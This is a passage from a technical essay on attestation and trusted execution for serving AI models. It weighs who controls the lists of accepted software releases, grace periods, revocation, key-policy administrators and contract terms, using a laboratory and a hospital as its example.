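| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
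| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator | Needs a second security component, which attackers can also target |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Registration is costly and needs a majority vote |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for Intel's scheme. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance as combining two roots of trust, the chip maker's and the data-centre operator's.

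The first four schemes protect the hospital against an outsider with a stolen key, but not against the cloud company if that company does the vouching. Sakurai's threat model also excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Proof of Cloud is better suited to guarding against a suspected operator because its members can inspect a machine in person and attach tamper-evident beacons. An auditor could also issue TEE Anchor certificates for servers that it has inspected and sealed. One inspection would not be enough, because De Meulemeester and colleagues' interposer takes only minutes to install.

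A register of machines also makes it possible to withdraw trust from a single machine. If one server in a group of 200 is suspect, removing its processor from the list reduces capacity by only 0.5%. Without a register, the hospital might have to reject a whole family of processors. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation can revoke a machine without waiting for the chip maker, but a cloud company may be slow to announce its own security failure. The laboratory and the hospital should therefore be able to block a processor themselves.

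### Failing closed or allowing a grace period

A service fails closed if it stops as soon as a check fails. With a grace period, it keeps running for a limited time while the operator corrects the problem. For outdated firmware, a party's rule could be

accept if the firmware is current, or if it is the previous version and t ≤ t₀ + g

where t is today's date, t₀ is the date on which the vendor released the new version and g is the length of the grace period. If the cloud company needs three weeks to update its machines, a strict policy could stop the service for three weeks after every firmware release. With g = 21 days, the service would keep running, but the flaw would stay open for those three weeks.

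The better choice depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an outage costs the hospital $5,000 a day, and a leak of its records would cost $10 million. Continuing is cheaper than stopping if the chance of a leak each day is below

5,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.05%

For an obscure flaw with no known attacks, the chance might be well below that level. If criminals are already using the flaw, the chance is probably much higher and the hospital should stop sending records.

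The laboratory may reach the opposite decision about the same flaw. If it also loses $5,000 a day during an outage but values its weights at $1 billion, its threshold is 0.0005%, a hundredth of the hospital's. At a daily risk of 0.01%, the hospital would want to continue and the laboratory would want to stop. Each should set the grace period for its own secret, because neither can fairly accept a risk on the other's behalf. In practice, the hospital would lose the service when the laboratory's shorter grace period ended.

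Counting the costs only in money also leaves out harm to patients. A day without the summaries is a nuisance if doctors use them only for routine letters, but a sudden stop could injure someone if an emergency department relies on them to find allergies and current medicines. That risk is a strong reason for a grace period, but also a reason not to rely on a service that another organisation can switch off.

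#### Silence from the key service

The parties also have to decide what happens when a check can't be completed. If the serving machine sends the laboratory a request to renew its permission and gets no answer, the laboratory may have withdrawn permission, or its key service may have failed. The policy could require the machine to stop at once if it receives a signed refusal, but let it run for a few more hours if it receives no reply.

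However, the cloud company controls the network and could block the refusal. A dishonest operator could therefore keep a withdrawn release running for as long as the service is allowed to run without a reply. A limit of four hours would let a hospital keep using the service through a short failure, whereas four weeks would make withdrawal almost meaningless.

Lists of revoked machines have a similar weakness. In Sakurai's design, the verifier does not have to use such a list, and a client without one would accept a machine that the organisation had already revoked. A client with an old list would miss recent revocations, so each list needs an expiry date after which clients refuse to connect until they have a new one.

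#### What the hospital can arrange in advance

A grace period makes sense only if a fix is coming. Vendors have promised no fix for the physical attacks on current processors, so a grace period would have no natural end. The parties have to decide whether where the machines are and how they are guarded make the risk acceptable, or move the work elsewhere.

The contract can set different responses for different failures:

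- If someone has extracted a key from a machine, both parties reject that machine at once.
- If attackers are using a flaw in a release, the parties withdraw it at once, even if nothing can replace it.
- If the firmware is out of date but nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw, the service continues until a fixed date.
- If a check fails because of a network fault, the service continues for a few hours.

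Besides the fallback release described earlier, the hospital could keep a smaller open model on its own machines, which would need no key from the laboratory and could run on a different make of processor. Its summaries might be worse, but the laboratory could withdraw a dangerous release and doctors would still have summaries to use. Staff should also practise working from the original records, in case both systems fail on the same night.

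## Who can change the list in practice

A contract can name the party that approves software, but the person who edits the list that the key service and the clients read may work for another company. That person has the technical power to make the machines accept a release, even without the formal authority to decide what the list contains. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation loses its integrity if an attacker can change the policies or reference values. An employee or supplier with the same access could do as much damage.

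Four questions help separate authority from power: who can add a measurement without anyone else's approval, who can block one, who can withdraw one, and who learns of the change. The table gives the formal answers for five systems. The MarbleRun row assumes the default approval rule and a manifest that lists exact hashes.

| System | Add alone | Block | Withdraw | Learn of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
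| NVIDIA's architecture | The key-release authority, meaning the model owner or its contractor | That authority, or the operator by not launching it | The key-release authority | Whoever reads the policy and key-release logs |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Nobody, unless one company is both builder and custodian | The builder or the custodian | The custodian, by refusing to renew | The signers, and anyone who receives the manifest |
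| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | Apple | Anyone who reads the public log |
| Tinfoil | Tinfoil | A client that pins a different release, for itself | Tinfoil, or a pinned client for itself | Anyone who reads the public log |
| MarbleRun | Nobody | Any user whose approval the rule requires | All users together | Every user who has to approve |

The table leaves out one power that every data owner has, which is to send nothing.

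NVIDIA's architecture and the services from Apple and Tinfoil all let one organisation add software alone. So does the Weight Custody Manifest if the laboratory runs its own key service, because both signatures then come from the laboratory. MarbleRun prevents this, but removing an exact hash is also a change to the manifest, so one reluctant user can keep a flawed release on the list. One user can quickly withdraw a release by raising the minimum version, as described earlier, but only for packages that the manifest accepts by signer and version.

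The data owner is the party most likely to miss a change. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires logs and audits to include the policy version and an identifier for the reference values, and requires a similar record of every key release. But it lists the customer's client software only as a user of the service's web address, and the signals required there are connection, health and certificate errors. A hospital that runs the machines itself can read the logs, while one that uses a separate cloud company might never learn that the policy had changed.

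### Who sets policy for whom

RFC 9334 defines two further roles that help identify who has control. The verifier owner configures the rules by which the verifier evaluates evidence, and the relying party owner configures the rules by which the relying party acts on the verifier's result. In both cases, "owner" means whoever has permission to set the policy, typically an administrator, regardless of who bought the server.

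The laboratory normally fills both roles at its own gate, but different organisations can easily fill them at the hospital's gate. When a customer uses Cohere's service on Intel processors, Intel runs the verifier but Cohere registers the policies the verifier applies. Cohere is therefore a verifier owner in RFC 9334's terms, even though the check is supposed to protect customers from Cohere.

The hospital can correct for this as relying party owner, but only if the verifier tells its client enough. Birkholz and colleagues allow a result to be a plain yes or no, or a fuller set of facts about the machine. Suppose the hospital and the verifier both accept R1 and R2, and the verifier owner then adds R5. Write V for the verifier's list and D for the hospital's. With a yes-or-no result, the client's rule is in effect

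accept r if r ∈ V

and R5 gets through. If the result also contains the measurement, the client can apply

accept r if r ∈ V and r ∈ D

and refuse R5. A hospital should therefore ask what the verifier's result contains before it spends money on an audited list of its own.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe ways to check the people and programs that set policy. A relying party can require the verifier to prove its state before trusting the verifier's results. It can also require its owner to pass attestation before it accepts a new policy from that owner. An attacker with a stolen password would then also need an approved computer. This doesn't restrain a dishonest administrator who already has a valid password and an approved computer.

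The same document recommends paying attention to the confidentiality of policies and reference values, because they can help an attacker understand a system's defences. A verifier owner could cite this legitimate concern as a reason not to publish its policy, but it can address the concern by showing the policy privately to the parties whose secrets depend on it.

### Control outside the formal list

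#### Administrators of the key policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the policy for the weights' key, or decide who may edit it, can in effect decrypt the weights. An attacker could therefore get the weights without breaking into a TEE, by tricking one of these people, infecting a workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover.

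These administrators may not all work for the laboratory. In the container version of the design, NVIDIA says that the software supplier and the platform operator control the configuration of the key broker, which hands out keys. Even if the laboratory writes the policy, it should find out who can log in to the system that enforces it. NVIDIA also allows administrators emergency ("break-glass") access if somebody approves it separately, and both the laboratory and the hospital have reason to ask who gives that approval.

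One safeguard is to require two administrators for every edit. Suppose six people can edit the policy, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least one account is

1 − 0.99^6 = 5.9%

and the chance of getting two or more is about 0.15%. But if one senior administrator can switch the rule off, the attacker needs only that person's account.

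If the laboratory runs the key service, it controls the safeguard, and outsiders have to take its word that the rule is in force. If the cloud provider owns the key service, it can bypass the rule. PALÆMON requires a board to approve updates to the key service itself, so members from several organisations control the safeguard.

#### Holders of release-signing keys

Anyone who holds a signing key that clients accept can add software, even if they aren't named in the formal approval procedure. Of the two safeguards, the log's operator and monitors control the public log, and the hospital controls the pin.

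Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) suggests another safeguard, which is to have the verifier also check the system that built the software. The post, which is about AI that runs on or near the devices that produce its data, notes that a signature shows where software came from but may not show whether the machine that built it met the verifier's policy. The check would use evidence that leads back to hardware the verifier accepts. Someone who stole only the signing key could then sign malicious code but could not show that an approved system had built it.

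The verifier owner controls this safeguard because it decides which build systems count as approved. If the verifier owner also holds the signing key, the safeguard protects customers from anyone who steals the key, but not from the verifier owner.

#### Makers of the client

The client contains trust anchors, the public keys of the organisations whose signatures it accepts. Birkholz and colleagues require that nobody can insert, delete or change an anchor without authorisation, but an official update to the client can do all three.

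Suppose version 3.1 of the hospital's client accepts only releases signed by the hospital's auditor, while version 3.2 also accepts releases signed by the laboratory. The laboratory can now add software without the auditor, even though nobody has edited the auditor's list. The company that ships the update has changed the rule for everyone who installs it.

A hospital can narrow this power by keeping the client at a fixed version and testing each new version before installing it. The test should check that the client rejects evidence from a release the hospital has not approved, because a client that accepts everything will pass any test that uses only approved software. The hospital controls this safeguard if it runs the client on its own servers. An iPhone user has no such control, because Apple writes the software for both the phone and the service. A public log of client releases, like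 the one Google keeps for its Android apps, would at least let outsiders see that the client had changed.

The software that runs the key service needs the same care. Pogorelec reports OPAQUE's claim that two independent builds of its software kit for the Weight Custody Manifest produced identical output across 5,948 files. This suggests that others could check the kit against its source, though the result would be more convincing coming from a company with no stake in the product.

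#### Companies that run verifiers

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Intel Trust Authority, the verifier in Cohere's system, as an independent attestation service. It is independent of Cohere, but Intel, which owns it, also made the processor. In Confidential Space, Google owns both the machines and the default verifier.

A company in this position could approve false evidence or reject a good release. It can also stop a service by accident if the verifier becomes unreachable, which is one of the three ways the check can fail, according to Birkholz and colleagues.

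Requiring approval from two unrelated verifiers guards against a false approval by either one, but it makes outages more likely. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available 99.8% of the time, and expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. As relying party owner, the hospital decides whether to require both approvals, but it can choose only from the verifiers that the service supports.

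If the hospital checks the evidence on its own machine, it no longer needs the verifier company, but it still has to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the processor with its key. Accepting only particular machines, as in the schemes described earlier, narrows that trust. Birkholz and colleagues point out that if the verifier stores those machines' keys directly, somebody must first confirm that the machines are sound, either by checking with the manufacturer or by analysing the security of each one.

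### What contracts and law add

Attestation can cause a client to withhold records, but it can't oblige a laboratory to warn the hospital about a change, submit to an audit or pay damages for a leak. Those duties have to come from a contract or the law.

The designs discussed so far contain very little contract wording. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do report that Amazon's service terms for Nitro, the basis of its confidential computing, guarantee that Amazon's operators have no access. Outsiders find such a promise hard to verify, so their paper points to a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group. The guarantee restricts Amazon's staff but doesn't prevent Amazon's customer from changing its own key policy. That customer may well be the laboratory, in which case the hospital may have no contract with Amazon to enforce.

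Microsoft says that customers who run AI on their own infrastructure become responsible for establishing trust in it. It advises them to list their sensitive assets, the software that can reach each one and who is responsible for each release decision. That list would be useful to attach to a contract, but Microsoft's post proposes no terms on audits, notice, liability or government orders. NVIDIA expects the parties to reach an agreement but doesn't draft one either.

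#### Audit rights and notice

For personal data, European law supplies some of the missing terms. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes data for another organisation to let that organisation audit it. If the company has general permission to use subcontractors, it must also announce any new one in time for the customer to object. But a laboratory can replace its serving code every week without hiring a new subcontractor, so the hospital needs a separate clause about code changes.

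That clause could require the laboratory to send each new measurement, the matching source version and the reason for the change ten working days before the release takes effect. The audit right should cover the key policy's edit history as well as the source code, since an auditor who reads only the code would not see that an administrator had briefly allowed a different program.

Pinning makes the notice clause much easier to enforce. If the laboratory forgets to announce a release, the hospital's client receives an unknown measurement and refuses to connect. The hospital learns of the release before sending any records and has evidence that the laboratory broke the agreement.

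#### Liability

The threat of damages gives a company a reason to be careful with changes that nobody else can see. That reason is weaker if the contract caps the damages. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and a leak costs the hospital $10 million. The hospital would recover at most 2% of its loss. Apart from fines and damage to its reputation, the laboratory would lose at most $200,000, so it would have little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the leak.

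The hospital could negotiate a higher cap for changes made without notice. The attestation records would help establish which release handled the data, but they would not show who edited a key policy. For that, the parties need a log that the suspected administrator cannot alter.

#### Compelled updates

Governments can override a contract. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write special software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so there was no final ruling on whether a court could compel such an update. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue notices requiring some companies to maintain technical means of access to communications. Companies may not disclose these notices without permission.

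A secret order could prevent the laboratory from giving the notice it had promised. The hospital's pin would still work, because the client rejects any measurement the hospital has not accepted, whatever the reason for the change. Joint approval also helps if the approvers answer to different governments, but much less if one country's authorities can give orders to all of them.

#### Sites without a connection

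Contracts matter more when the parties cannot update a policy remotely. Microsoft notes that AI systems at disconnected sites cannot rely on live policy updates or revocation and have to verify software locally. It recommends a renewable lease on secrets, much like the renewals in the Weight Custody Manifest.

At such a site, the customer's staff may administer the verifier, so the laboratory can have the formal right to withdraw a release but not the technical power. The machine could then keep running the release until the lease expired. A contract could oblige the hospital to install a withdrawal within 24 hours of receiving it by telephone or courier. The laboratory would have to trust the hospital to comply, but the lease would still limit how long the withdrawn release could run if it did not.

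### Whether separate vetoes remove the need for a final say

Arguably, nobody needs final authority over the list. The laboratory has the key to the weights, the hospital has the records and the cloud company has the machines. A software release can use all three only if each owner agrees, so no owner has to obey another.

This works well when each owner checks the release before handing anything over. The LoRA service in the previous section comes close to this arrangement. If the adapter's owner and the client had disagreed about a release, the service would not have run, but neither would have exposed a secret. The argument is also strong for a new project, when no one depends on the service yet and any party can leave with little loss.

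#### When a party cannot see the change

A veto is useful only if the party holding it knows when there is a release to consider. If a hospital's client software accepts every release signed by the laboratory, the hospital still has the right to refuse one, but it is not notified when there is a decision to make.

A hospital that notices the new measurement may still be unable to judge it. Microsoft notes that a provider's valuable property can include the components that handle its weights, and that these may deserve the same controlled release as the weights. If the laboratory encrypts its serving code for this reason, the hospital can see that the hash has changed but can't read the new program, so it has to accept the change on trust or lose the service. The hospital's power to refuse a change protects it much better if an auditor may read the code under a confidentiality agreement.

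#### When a party cannot afford to leave

Dependence weakens a veto even when everything is visible. Let C be the cost of leaving the service, H the harm from a leak and p the extra chance of a leak that a change creates. On cost alone, the hospital should leave if

p × H > C

If a leak would cost a hospital $10 million, and leaving the service would cost it $2 million in new software, testing and staff training, the hospital would stay unless a change to the list raised the chance of a leak by more than 20 percentage points. Before the hospital joined, walking away would have cost almost nothing, so it could have refused a much smaller risk.

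The laboratory may know this. If it has 200 customers of similar size, losing the hospital would cost it about 0.5% of its revenue, so it can insist on the change. A small laboratory that earned most of its income from one large hospital group would be in the opposite position, and might have to approve code it considered unsafe for its weights. In either case, both parties control their own assets, but one of them largely decides what goes on the list.

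The weaker party can protect its veto by keeping C low. For the hospital, this means keeping the fallback model working, storing its prompts and test questions in a format other services can use, and negotiating the right to stay on the last accepted release for, say, six months. That right would have to end early if someone found a serious flaw in the old release.

#### When the person at risk owns nothing in the exchange

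The argument also assumes that the party with the veto bears the harm. Patients bear much of the harm from a leak of their records, but the hospital decides whether to send those records. A hospital under financial pressure might accept a risk that its patients would refuse, particularly if leaving the service would cost it $2 million. One remedy is to require a patient representative, with access to independent technical advice, to approve each new release before the hospital can accept it.
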